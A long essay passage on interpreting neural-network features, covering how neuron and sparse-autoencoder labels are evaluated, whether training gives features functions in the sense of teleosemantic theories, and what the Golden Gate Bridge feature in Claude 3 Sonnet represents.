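Even the best of these scores, a correlation of 0.195, is low and accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in activation. Workers' mistakes probably reduced the scores, since workers misjudged about 13 percent of images in a trial. Single neurons are also harder to label than autoencoder units because so many neurons are polysemantic.

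The ranking may be more informative than the scores. Linear Explanations was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why it came first. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect both use large language models and can write detailed descriptions. The researchers suggest that focusing on the top images makes these descriptions too specific, so they can describe ten images accurately but fit the thousands of others poorly.

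### Labels with more than one concept

If a neuron responds to several things, its label can include all of them. The simplest such label is a disjunction, such as "cat or dog". Linear Explanations can also produce a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, which predicts a stronger response to dogs than to cats, a difference that a disjunction cannot express. Clustered Compositional Explanations divides a neuron's activation range into five parts and labels each one separately.

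Oikarinen and colleagues compared simple and complex labels on two networks, using an image-and-text model to judge whether each image fitted a label. Allowing several concepts per label raised the score of one version of Linear Explanations from 0.179 to 0.292 on the first network, with an average of 4.4 concepts per neuron, and from 0.270 to 0.324 on the second, with an average of two. Longer labels did not always score higher. INVERT's logical combinations raised its score from 0.187 to 0.234 on the first network but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.110 on the second.

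Autoencoder units sometimes need multi-concept labels, but less often than neurons do. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested the language model Gemma 2 2B on four parts of speech. For each part of speech, they identified the 80 neurons and the 80 autoencoder units with the highest average activation. About 38 percent of the top neurons were common to all four parts of speech, compared with about 18 percent of the top units in an autoencoder with 16,000 units. A larger autoencoder had even less overlap.

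Fereidouni and colleagues add that a unit shared between concepts may still distinguish them by how strongly it activates. For example, a unit might activate weakly on nouns and strongly on verbs. A yes-or-no test would show that it responds to both, and a list of its top inputs would show only verbs, but neither would reveal that the strength of the activation carries information. Strength also carries information in the cells in Neander's clause about analogs, whose rate of firing represents a length.

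A neuron can be strongly connected with one concept and also connected with others. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) measured both the strength and the exclusivity of these connections in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital records and used patients' diagnoses as the concepts. A neuron's saliency for a diagnosis is the mutual information between the two, scaled to between 0 and 1. Its selectivity is that saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the diagnoses. If there were four diagnoses, a neuron with a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of the others would have a selectivity of 0.5 for heart failure. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons passed statistical tests for both saliency and selectivity.

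Selectivity depends on which concepts are on the list. Removing two of the other diagnoses in this example would raise the selectivity for heart failure to 0.75 without changing the neuron. Rupert's theory of content has a similar weakness, because its results depend on which kinds count as candidates.

### Labels written from a feature's effects

All the labels so far describe what activates a feature. An output-based label describes what happens to the model's output when the feature is active. The two labels can differ even for a simple feature. Suppose a feature is active on the word "New" in discussions of American cities and makes the model more likely to continue with "York". An input-based label would be *"New" in the name of a city*, while an output-based one might be *about to write "York"*.

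Researchers write such a label by changing the feature's activation and observing how the output changes. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies this idea to images. The method amplifies or suppresses a feature and reconstructs the image to show what the feature contributes. A language model then predicts which of two new images will activate the feature more. The study compares predictions based on the top-activating images alone with predictions based on other material, including the altered reconstructions and the images with the lowest activation.

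This still tests what activates the feature, even when the description comes partly from the feature's effects. Oikarinen and colleagues, who tested only input-based labels, say that output-based labels need different evaluation methods. A description might predict a feature's effects perfectly but its activations badly, or the reverse. In the first case, a low simulation score would not show that the description was wrong.

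### What a guarantee can cover

Statistics can help with labelling errors that arise because researchers examine a limited number of inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as the reverse of ordinary machine learning. The researcher searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches a given part of a network, rather than searching for a network that matches a given human concept.

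Suppose that there are *k* candidate labels and *n* inputs, drawn independently from the same source. A label's accuracy is the share of inputs on which its prediction is right. The theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every label's measured accuracy is within *r* of its true accuracy, where:

r = √( log(2k/δ) / 2n )

The label with the highest measured accuracy is then at most 2*r* less accurate than the best label on the list. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.023, so the chosen label is within about 5 percentage points of the best.

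Accuracy is easy to estimate, but it says little about a feature that is rarely active. In the earlier example, a label that never predicted any activity would be right 99.5 percent of the time. A more useful measure is the AUROC, the probability that the feature is more active on a random input that fits the label than on a random one that does not. But the AUROC is harder to estimate for rare concepts. If a share *p* of inputs fits the label, the margin of error becomes:

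r = √( log(2k/δ) / (2p(1 − p)n) )

For a concept present in one input out of a thousand, the margin in the same example rises from 0.023 to about 0.73, which is too large to be useful for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.023 again would take about ten million inputs.

Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of possible labels instead of a single one. They build the set by repeating the search on many resampled versions of the data, with a guaranteed probability that it contains the right label. This seems a more honest way to report an uncertain result than giving only the best-scoring label.

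These guarantees apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample. They would not have prevented the illusion in BERT, since each dataset could give strong statistical support to its own label for neuron 221. The "right" label is also only the best match on the list of candidates. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a network that diagnoses pneumonia has a neuron that supposedly detects cloudiness in the lungs but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its X-rays. If the markings were not among the candidates, no amount of data from that hospital would lead to the correct label.

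### How good labels are now

Current labels usually give information about when a feature is active, but many leave out conditions that matter. An informal test in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a rough idea of how many. The researchers had language models turn a sample of labels into exact search patterns, then compared the patterns' matches with the features' activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995. The others were too broad to varying degrees, in the way that the label "Tom" would be too broad for a feature that also requires "Hello".

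High scores on the standard tests are weaker evidence than they appear. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share features and their labels. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in each active example and 3.6 in each inactive one. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the inactive examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

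This does not mean that the language models were cheating. When Chen removed the clue, the score of the one model from the original tests that he could run again hardly changed. It does mean that a high score is not enough to show that a label is good, because a method that ignores the label can score even higher. (Chen also cites studies in which features from untrained networks score nearly as well as those from trained ones.)

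Chen then ran a cleaner test on ordinary web text, cutting the passages at random points so that a token's position could not help predict its activation. Across 49 autoencoder features from the small language model GPT-2, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the correct labels, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The labels clearly helped, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation from token to token.

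Some of the shortfall may come from the scorer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored only 0.194 on the same passages and labels. Chen did not run any of the leading closed language models on this test, and a stronger model might score higher with the same labels.

Experts can do much better with a favourable selection of features. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a system that searches medical texts, and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their combined judgments were right for 27 of 30 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the real answers. The researchers had drawn the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result shows that some labels are good but does not show that most are.

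The design of a network also affects how accurately its features can be labelled. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Labels for its neurons had an average accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

Comparisons across studies are less reliable, because a difference between two published scores may come from how the features were tested rather than from the features themselves. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the choice of text, the sampling of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of its instructions together affect scores more than the type of autoencoder does.

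Some failures are hard to see in a list of top inputs. *DECODE* describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but is inactive in certain cases because another feature is active instead. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that a feature with clear top inputs may stop being active when someone rewords a passage without changing its meaning. This happened mostly to rare features, in autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of units to be active at once. The missing cases never appear among a feature's activations, so finding them requires collecting inputs that should activate the feature according to its label.

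## Whether training gives a network feature a function

A toad's cells have functions because natural selection kept them for what they did. On Neander's theory, a cell's firing represents something only because of this history, so the theory applies to a network feature only if the feature has a comparable history. Networks do not reproduce, so that history would have to be their training.

### Training as selection

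A network begins with random weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. During training, a program runs the network on examples and calculates the loss, a measure of how bad its outputs are. It then changes every weight *w* slightly:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here *L* is the loss, η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased. The program therefore changes each weight in the direction that would improve the outputs.

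Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce error tend to last, as traits that aid survival do, and a pattern of weights has whatever function it was kept for. They accept that mutations are random while training moves weights towards a lower loss, but they deny that this matters, because both processes supply a goal, and so a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

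Natural selection also compares many organisms, whereas training usually adjusts a single network, so a weight has earlier values rather than ancestors. But it has its present value because of how similar values affected the loss, and the selected-effects account requires this kind of explanation. Shea's theory already counts learning as a source of functions, so, as Landau and Keren point out, a language model need not have evolved in order to have representations.

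Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that uses a network called SmartCredit to assess a customer, Lucie. The network's output is 550. It learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With different training examples, the same starting network could have come to judge people's politics instead. The bank has to mention this history to explain why 550 is an assessment of Lucie's creditworthiness.

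### What training kept a feature for

Lucie then points to one neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, because only the network as a whole assesses her. The same objection could apply to any single feature, since training lowers one total loss and changes all the weights together. But an animal's survival also depends on all its organs together, and biologists can still distinguish the heart's contribution from the lungs'.

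The mathematics of training allows a similar distinction. For a weight *w* leading into a neuron whose activation on input *n* is a_n:

∂L/∂w = Σ (∂L/∂a_n) × (∂a_n/∂w)

The sum runs over all the inputs, and ∂L/∂a_n measures how the loss would change if the neuron were more active on input *n*. Training therefore tends to strengthen the neuron's response to inputs where responding lowers the loss, and to weaken it where responding raises the loss. So the neuron has the weights it has partly because of how responding to particular kinds of input affected the loss.

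Suppose three neurons are each active on both recipes and contracts. Late in training, researchers silence each neuron on one kind of text at a time and measure the change in the total loss. The results might be:

| Neuron | Change when silent on recipes | Change when silent on contracts |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +6 |
| B | +10 | 0 |
| C | +10 | −2 |

A's responses to recipes and contracts both reduce error, so training presumably favoured both, and it would be hard to call A's activity on contracts a mistake. B's response to contracts makes no difference to the predictions. It may be left over from the random starting weights, and it is a by-product, like the heart's thumping. C's response to contracts makes the predictions worse, but it may have survived training because the same weights produce the useful response to recipes. B and C plausibly have the function of responding only to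 recipes, so they make a mistake when they respond to a contract. Yet all three neurons could have the same top-activating inputs.

This test measures what a neuron contributes now, but its function depends on what it contributed while training was shaping it. Researchers would have to repeat the test on copies of the model saved during training. The results would also be only as precise as the categories the researchers compared. If every recipe in the data contained an ingredient list, the test would not show whether training favoured a response to recipes or to ingredient lists.

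### The world or the next word

Language models do most of their learning in pre-training, by predicting the next token of existing text. The loss at this stage depends only on tokens, so one could argue that a model's features can have functions concerning words but not the things words refer to, such as bridges.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether the internal states of a model trained on text can be about anything outside text. The title refers to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the same question about older AI systems. People use "grounding" for several relations, including links between words and sensory states or between words and other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem concerns only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. In *How Do We Ground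 ‘Grounding’?* (2026), Cojocariu agrees on this but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

On their account, an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and a process of selection must have given it the function of doing so. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) stresses that neither condition requires direct causal contact with that thing. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model can likewise get information about the world through the people who wrote its training text.

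The condition about selection is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a common method, people rank the model's answers by standards that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the first. Since the truth of an answer depends on the world, internal states that help the model give true answers can acquire functions that concern the world.

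Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has such states, when models already write impressively without it. But a small amount of selection can give a trait a new function. A more serious worry is that a feature may survive fine-tuning only because fine-tuning hardly affected it. To gain a function in this way, the feature must have persisted *because* it helped the model give true answers. Another worry is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training may favour features that track the raters' beliefs rather than the facts.

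Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in some domains. Othello-GPT's record of which discs are "mine" and "yours" helped it predict legal moves, so the record acquired the function of carrying information about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein extend the idea to ordinary text, suggesting that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook.

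Grindrod challenges this by imagining a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would presumably learn to predict that language well, so successful prediction does not require any connection with the world. Patrick Butlin also argued in 2021 that prediction concerns only relations between words, though Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position. The example shows that pre-training need not produce functions concerning the world, but it does not rule out that pre-training sometimes does. Similarly, a toad's cells could have a function concerning worms even if some other creature had evolved to respond to patterns on a screen.

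A more important difference is that the toad benefits from eating worms, while the model does not benefit from the Golden Gate Bridge. In pre-training, the model succeeds by predicting what a writer wrote, even when the writer was wrong. If thousands of people had written that the bridge is in Los Angeles, training would have favoured predicting that claim. To help predict the next words, a feature needs to track what the writer is writing about, which is a fact outside the text but not a fact about the bridge. The feature's content may therefore be closer to *the writer is discussing the Golden Gate Bridge*.

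Every move in Othello-GPT's training data was legal, so the data contained no such mistakes. But nobody needs a physical board to generate random legal games. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that games have their own worlds, containing pieces and positions that are not parts of language.

Robots provide a clearer case. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movements together. They argue that some internal states of these models persist because they help the robot act successfully. A feature that training kept because it guided a gripper to a cup would be much like a toad's T5.2 cell.

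### The training data as normal conditions

Biologists have to reconstruct the conditions in which a toad's ancestors lived, but a network's training data are often still on file. Those data count as normal conditions only where the system did what it was selected for. If a feature was active on garbled web pages and made the predictions worse there, those pages are not normal cases, however many there were. Models also go through several stages of training on different data, so a feature may acquire one function in pre-training and another in fine-tuning.

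A function can extend to inputs outside the training data. If training kept a feature because it responded to discussions of the bridge, the feature is correct to activate on an article about the bridge written years later. Activating on a meaningless string of characters would be an error, because nobody is discussing the bridge. If the strength of a feature's activation mirrors some quantity, Neander's clause about analogs might also allow the feature to represent values of that quantity that never occurred in training.

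The answer is less clear when two properties always occurred together in training. For example, a neuron in a network that diagnoses pneumonia might respond to one hospital's marking on X-rays, which in training appeared on every case of pneumonia and no others. At another hospital, which does not use the marking, the neuron stays inactive when a patient has pneumonia. On Neander's theory, this is probably not an error, because the neuron responded to X-rays in virtue of the marking, which is absent here. A theory that bases content on how a response is used could count it as an error, because training favoured the response for helping to diagnose pneumonia.

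In many systems the weights stop changing once training ends, so later inputs cannot give a feature a new function through further training. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a feature might still gain a function when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as colour names paired with their numerical codes. The examples set a standard of success for the task. Any function gained this way is temporary, because the weights stay the same.

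### The autoencoder's function and the model's

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder separately and leave the model's weights fixed, so the autoencoder's units are not parts of the model. Since no unit ever helped the model predict a word, training cannot have kept it for doing so. If a unit has a function, it is to help researchers describe the model's activations, much as the mercury in a thermometer has the function of showing people the temperature.

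The unit's direction in the model's activations may have a function of its own. Training may have led early layers to produce activity along that direction, and later layers to use it, because this improved the model's predictions. But a direction can be useful for reconstructing activations even if no later layer is sensitive to it. To find out whether later layers use it, researchers have to change the activity in the model itself, as they did with Othello-GPT.

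Researchers commonly replace all of a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much this worsens the model's predictions, compared with replacing the activations with zeros. This tests the autoencoder as a whole, so a good result does not show that any particular unit corresponds to something the model uses.

### Good labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, investigated whether a unit's label depends on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions:

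| Version | Weights and inputs |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary trained model |
| Untrained | The model's original weights, before any training |
| Randomised | Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Partly randomised | The same, but with the trained embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token) left in place |
| Control | The trained model, but with new random numbers for a token each time it appears |

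They trained autoencoders on activations from each version, using 100 million tokens of text. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, then labelled 100 randomly chosen units from each autoencoder and judged whether marked words fitted the labels. The judgements were scored by AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The randomised versions scored relatively badly in the smallest models, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

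One possible explanation is that random layers preserve patterns already present in language. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture of a few active items from a long list *z*, so x = Dz plus noise. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives Wx = (WD)z plus altered noise, which is still a mixture of the same few items. An autoencoder can therefore find units that respond consistently to particular words. It cannot do so in the control, because the words no longer have consistent inputs. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks make such patterns more pronounced, and left open which effect matters more.

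The units were not all alike, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens, using its entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of the unit's total activation across its top-activating examples that falls on token *t*. A unit active on a single token scores 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3. In trained models the average score rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later units were more abstract. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way.

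Some earlier results were more favourable to the standard tests. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think that the one-layer result fits the larger gap they found in small models, and that chess may differ from language because its useful concepts need not be rare. They allow that autoencoders can find learned features, but deny that high average scores show that an autoencoder has found them.

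Many of the labels for random networks may well be accurate, since a unit that is active on one word does respond to that word. But in a fully randomised network, only the autoencoder has been trained. No training favoured any of the network's own responses, so on a functional theory its activations represent nothing and cannot misrepresent anything. A good label is therefore poor evidence that a feature has a function.

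### Swampman

The random networks have no training history, and they also predict text very badly. Defenders of historical theories might take them to show that representation requires a history, but an opponent can say that they fail to represent because they lack the right organisation. Separating the two explanations requires a system that has the organisation but not the history.

Donald Davidson described such a case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and produces Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman talks and plans as Davidson does, but has no evolutionary past. The equivalent for a network would be a set of random starting weights that happened to match those of a trained model exactly. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its weights come from the original's training. The accidental duplicate's "bridge" feature would be active on the same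 passages as the original's and have the same effects on what the model writes, but on a historical theory it would represent nothing.

Millikan accepts this consequence for Swampman. She argues that scientific categories group things that are alike for a reason, whereas Swampman is like us only by coincidence, so our intuition that he has representations carries little weight. According to Landau and Keren, Shea holds that Swampman would have no settled contents at first but could acquire them by learning from feedback. The duplicate network could also acquire settled contents through further training.

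*What really lives in the swamp?* grants that Millikan has answered the usual argument, but proposes a different one. Just as scientists can test whether a part of the brain contributes to a task by removing it and seeing whether performance gets worse, philosophers can imagine a subject without its history and see whether scientific explanations get worse. Suppose Davidson and Swampman go to different laboratories, and the scientists don't know which of them they are studying. Both groups could explain their subject's memory and navigation equally well, so these explanations do not seem to depend on the subject's history. Replying that Swampman soon begins to learn does not help, since he could go to the laboratory before then.

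The argument is persuasive for much of the work on neural networks. Changing the "bridge" feature would have the same effects in the trained model and its accidental duplicate, and researchers could explain those effects without knowing which model they had. A defender of history has a better case about mistakes. If a passage about another bridge activates the feature, researchers can describe what happens next in either model, but they need a standard to call the activation an error. They can appeal to what training favoured in the trained model, but for the duplicate they would need another standard, perhaps what its users want it to do.

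## Whether an activation-based label can settle what a feature represents

Researchers who label a feature seldom know how training shaped it, but they have its activations and the inputs that produced them. In one way these data are far better than a biologist's data on a toad, because anyone with the model's weights can compute the feature's activation on any text. But even a complete record of activations would not show that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge rather than something in the causal chain between the bridge and the feature.

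### From the bridge to the feature

For a model that reads text, the causal chain runs roughly as follows:

bridge → writer → text → tokens → activations in earlier layers → feature

The first step is looser than any in the toad's case. A worm has to be there to reflect light into the toad's eye, but people write about the bridge from other continents, and in novels where it has collapsed. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) points out that occurrences of words are often "radically decoupled" from occurrences of what they refer to. So *someone is discussing the bridge*, the content that pre-training seemed to favour, is a better candidate for the feature's content than *the bridge is in front of the writer*, which would make most of the feature's activations errors.

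Suppose the feature is active in each of the cases below. The candidates then give different verdicts:

| Case | *The bridge is in front of the writer* | *Someone is discussing the bridge* | *This is one of the strings that activate the feature* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor on the bridge describes it | right | right | right |
| A guidebook author describes it from memory | wrong | right | right |
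| A visitor looks at another bridge and calls it the Golden Gate | wrong | doubtful | right |
| A program prints the bridge's name at random | wrong | wrong | right |

### Why reliability favours the exact set of inputs

The last column can never contain an error, because a trained network is deterministic. Given the same string of tokens, it computes the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. (A chatbot's answers vary because a program picks each word at random, using the probabilities that the model has already computed.) Let S be the set of all strings on which the feature is active. Then:

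P(feature active | string in S) = 1

P(string in S | feature active) = 1

On the forward reading of "most reliable cause", S ties with every smaller set inside it, including those with a single string. On the backward reading, S ties with every larger set that contains it. Only S scores 1 on both readings.

More elaborate formulas give the same answer. The one formula that passed Roche and Sober's two tests scores a candidate X by Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)², where B means that the feature is active. Let p be Pr(B) and q be Pr(X | B). X and B occur together with probability qp, so Pr(X) is at least qp. The score is therefore at most q²(1 − p²), which is highest when q is 1, and S reaches that maximum of 1 − p².

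Reliability alone never justifies a label on which some activations are errors. If "the Golden Gate Bridge" refers to exactly the strings in S, the set that activates the feature, then no activation can be an error. If it refers to anything else, then S is a more reliable cause of the activations than whatever the label refers to.

One could reply that S is an enormous and shapeless list, and that we should prefer a simpler content. But there is a simple condition much closer to the feature than the bridge is. A sparse-autoencoder unit is active whenever

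w · x + c > 0

where *x* is the list of activations it receives and training has fixed *w* and *c*. Every string in S produces activations that meet this one short condition. Balthazar's objection to constancy mechanisms, that the many stimuli behind a state may share a simple property, thus applies to every such unit.

Activations alone cannot justify a label such as "the bridge". The label needs a further premise, which could be that training favoured the response because it helped the model with material about the bridge, and that responding to particular strings was only a means to this. Philosophers have proposed conditions for distal content that offer some ways to test that premise.

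### Languages, pictures and new names

The bridge feature comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence they showed. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. The autoencoder therefore cannot have learned to group the pictures with the text, so the model itself must bring them together along this direction.

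The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to satisfy the many-routes condition, since text in each language, and each picture, can activate it without the others. This variety rules out both *the English words "Golden Gate Bridge"* and *text about the bridge* as the feature's content. But every route contains either a mention or a picture of the bridge, so the evidence fits *something here mentions or shows the bridge* as well as it fits the bridge itself.

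The recruitment condition is harder to apply. Dretske's animal can learn new signs of the same object, but a model with frozen weights has a fixed set S of strings. A different feature in the same model, which is active on the names of functions that add numbers, shows why this may not matter. If a program defines a function called "bar" that adds, the feature is active on "bar" when the program later calls it, but not if "bar" multiplies. The feature is even active when "bar" only calls another function that adds.

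The prompt has therefore turned an arbitrary name into a sign of addition. The whole string, including the definition, was already in S, but that doesn't show that nothing new happened. We would say that a rat had learned the smell of a snake even if we could describe it as having a fixed response to every possible history of experience. The rat keeps what it has learned, while the model loses the new sign when the prompt ends, but Dretske's argument requires an open-ended list of signs and does not obviously require those signs to last.

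The same test would be easy to run on the bridge feature. A prompt could say that a family calls the Golden Gate Bridge "Old Rusty", and the researcher could check whether the feature is active on "Old Rusty" a page later. In a control prompt, "Old Rusty" would be the family's name for their car.

For constancy, the feature should stay active when the wording changes but the subject does not. The Wikipedia sentences are a small sample of such changes. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure more generally how reliably a feature responds to text that fits its label, partly because such text is hard to generate without bias. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 blog post, suggests the simpler first step of searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and checking how often the feature is active on it.

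The converse test keeps the stimulus the same and changes the property. A feature for errors in computer code passed a version of this test. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but inactive on the same misspelling in directions written in ordinary English. It was also active on attempts to divide by zero, which involve no misspelling. Its content is therefore very unlikely to be a particular string of letters.

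These results make it reasonable to think that the bridge feature tracks what a passage or picture is about. They do not rule out that it represents the condition on *x* instead, because every route to the feature satisfies that condition. Ruling this out requires a theory on which nearby causes do not count as what a feature represents, and the experiments cannot provide one.

### Matching structures instead of single inputs

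Another approach, which Shea's theory also allows, appeals to structural correspondence, in which relations among a set of states mirror relations among the things they represent. Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who gave three language models prompts containing colour words. Although the models had learned only from text, words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the arrangement of these activations matched a standard map of perceived colour to a modest but statistically significant degree.

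Some writers take such results to answer an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller imagine a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages between two English speakers. It could produce convincing replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered one, so its internal states seemingly can't be about coconuts. If structure can fix content, this lack of contact may not matter.

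Williams replies that structural correspondences are far too easy to find. Distances between a frog's brain states, for example, might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The system must also exploit the correspondence, which means that later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states and that the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the things represented.

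In language models, the main alternative to a feature representing something in the world is that it represents a pattern in text. Colour words that people use in similar ways may produce similar activations, and people use them in similar ways because the colours are similar. The activations would then match the colours as a side effect of matching the statistics of language.

Williams proposes testing cases where a country's capital differs from the city most often mentioned with it. Australia's capital is Canberra, but writers may mention Australia more often alongside Sydney. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the true country-capital pairs more closely, then adjust them to fit the common word pairs, and see which change improves the model's performance more. What counts as an improvement depends on how the model was trained. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and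 hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one whose further training had rewarded true answers.

An experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) comes close to this. They pushed activations for a city away from the values that a probe associated with its real coordinates, and two models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams objects that both models had learned only to predict text, so the experimenters should have measured success by how probable the words were, not by whether the answers were true. The experimenters also did not compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the activations' match with word statistics.

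For the bridge feature, a correspondence with the map of San Francisco would be better evidence than a list of top inputs, if the model used that correspondence. But the same rival interpretation would still be possible, because places that are close together also tend to appear in the same texts.

### One feature and two kinds of input

Even if we settle that a feature concerns what a text is about, it may be active on texts about A and sometimes on texts about B. It might represent "A or B", or it might represent A and misrepresent B as A. The researcher might also have treated two representational vehicles as one.

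Superposition is one source of the third possibility. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of properties into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five properties and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important when all five were usually present. When each property was rarely present, the network stored more than two, along directions that were not all at right angles.

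Features whose directions overlap can interfere with each other. Let the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge be (1, 0) and the direction for another landmark be (0.28, 0.96). If a passage about the other landmark produces an activity of 5 along that landmark's direction, the activations are 1.4 and 4.8. The activity along the bridge direction is therefore 1.4, although nothing in the passage concerns the bridge. A later layer can remove this activity by subtracting 2 and replacing negative results with zero, which would still leave 3 when a passage about the bridge produces an activity of 5. If later layers remove the 1.4 as noise in this way, it seems wrong to say that the model has mistaken the landmark for the bridge.

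Superposition is only one explanation of polysemantic neurons. A network with two neurons and only two properties to represent may still mix both properties into each neuron. A feature can also look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the right concept. Someone who had never heard of torque might be puzzled by a feature that is active on spanners, seesaws and door handles.

Sparse autoencoders should separate mixed directions, but they introduce other problems. One is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a general unit with several specific ones. In Grindrod's example, a small autoencoder has units for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*. A larger one may instead have six units for combinations such as *blue square* and *red circle*.

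Because its training penalizes activity, an autoencoder with spare units can reduce its loss by combining properties, whether or not the model treats the combination as a single property. Suppose *blue* and *square* have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Using a separate unit for each at strength 1 adds a penalty of 2λ. A single unit for their sum has a direction of length √2, so using it at strength 1 rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41λ.

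The same arithmetic produces absorption. If a general unit for *women's names* and a specific unit for "Lily" would both be active on "Lily", the training loss is lower when the "Lily" unit includes the direction for women's names and the general unit stays inactive. The general unit then responds to women's names except "Lily". The information that Lily is a woman's name is still in the model's activations, so the general unit's inactivity does not show that the model fails to recognise it as one.

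Grindrod concludes that a unit that helps rebuild an activation need not be a basic part of meaning. One could print every English word, cut the sheets into strips and reassemble the words from them, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. The choice of units may also be unstable. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that only seven of 22 safety-related features listed for Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest autoencoder have counterparts in the list for its largest. A commenter replies that the lists were probably not exhaustive.

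Each diagnosis predicts something different:

| Diagnosis | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The feature represents "A or B" | Later layers treat A and B alike, and silencing the feature makes predictions worse on both |
| It represents A and is mistaken about B | On B, the model acts as if A were present, and silencing the feature improves its predictions |
| Interference | Activity on B is weak, rises and falls with activity along another direction, and has little effect on later layers |
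| Two vehicles in one unit | A and B produce different patterns in the model's activations, and later layers use them differently |
| Absorption | The feature is inactive on some As, where a more specific unit with an overlapping direction is active |

The bridge feature's weaker activations could fall under several of these. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 passages fitted the label. The passages that activated the feature most strongly all fitted well, and those that activated it more weakly fitted less well. The researchers suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence, or that the feature responds weakly to related ideas such as other San Francisco landmarks. Alternatively, the autoencoder may separate directions imperfectly, nearby directions may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong.

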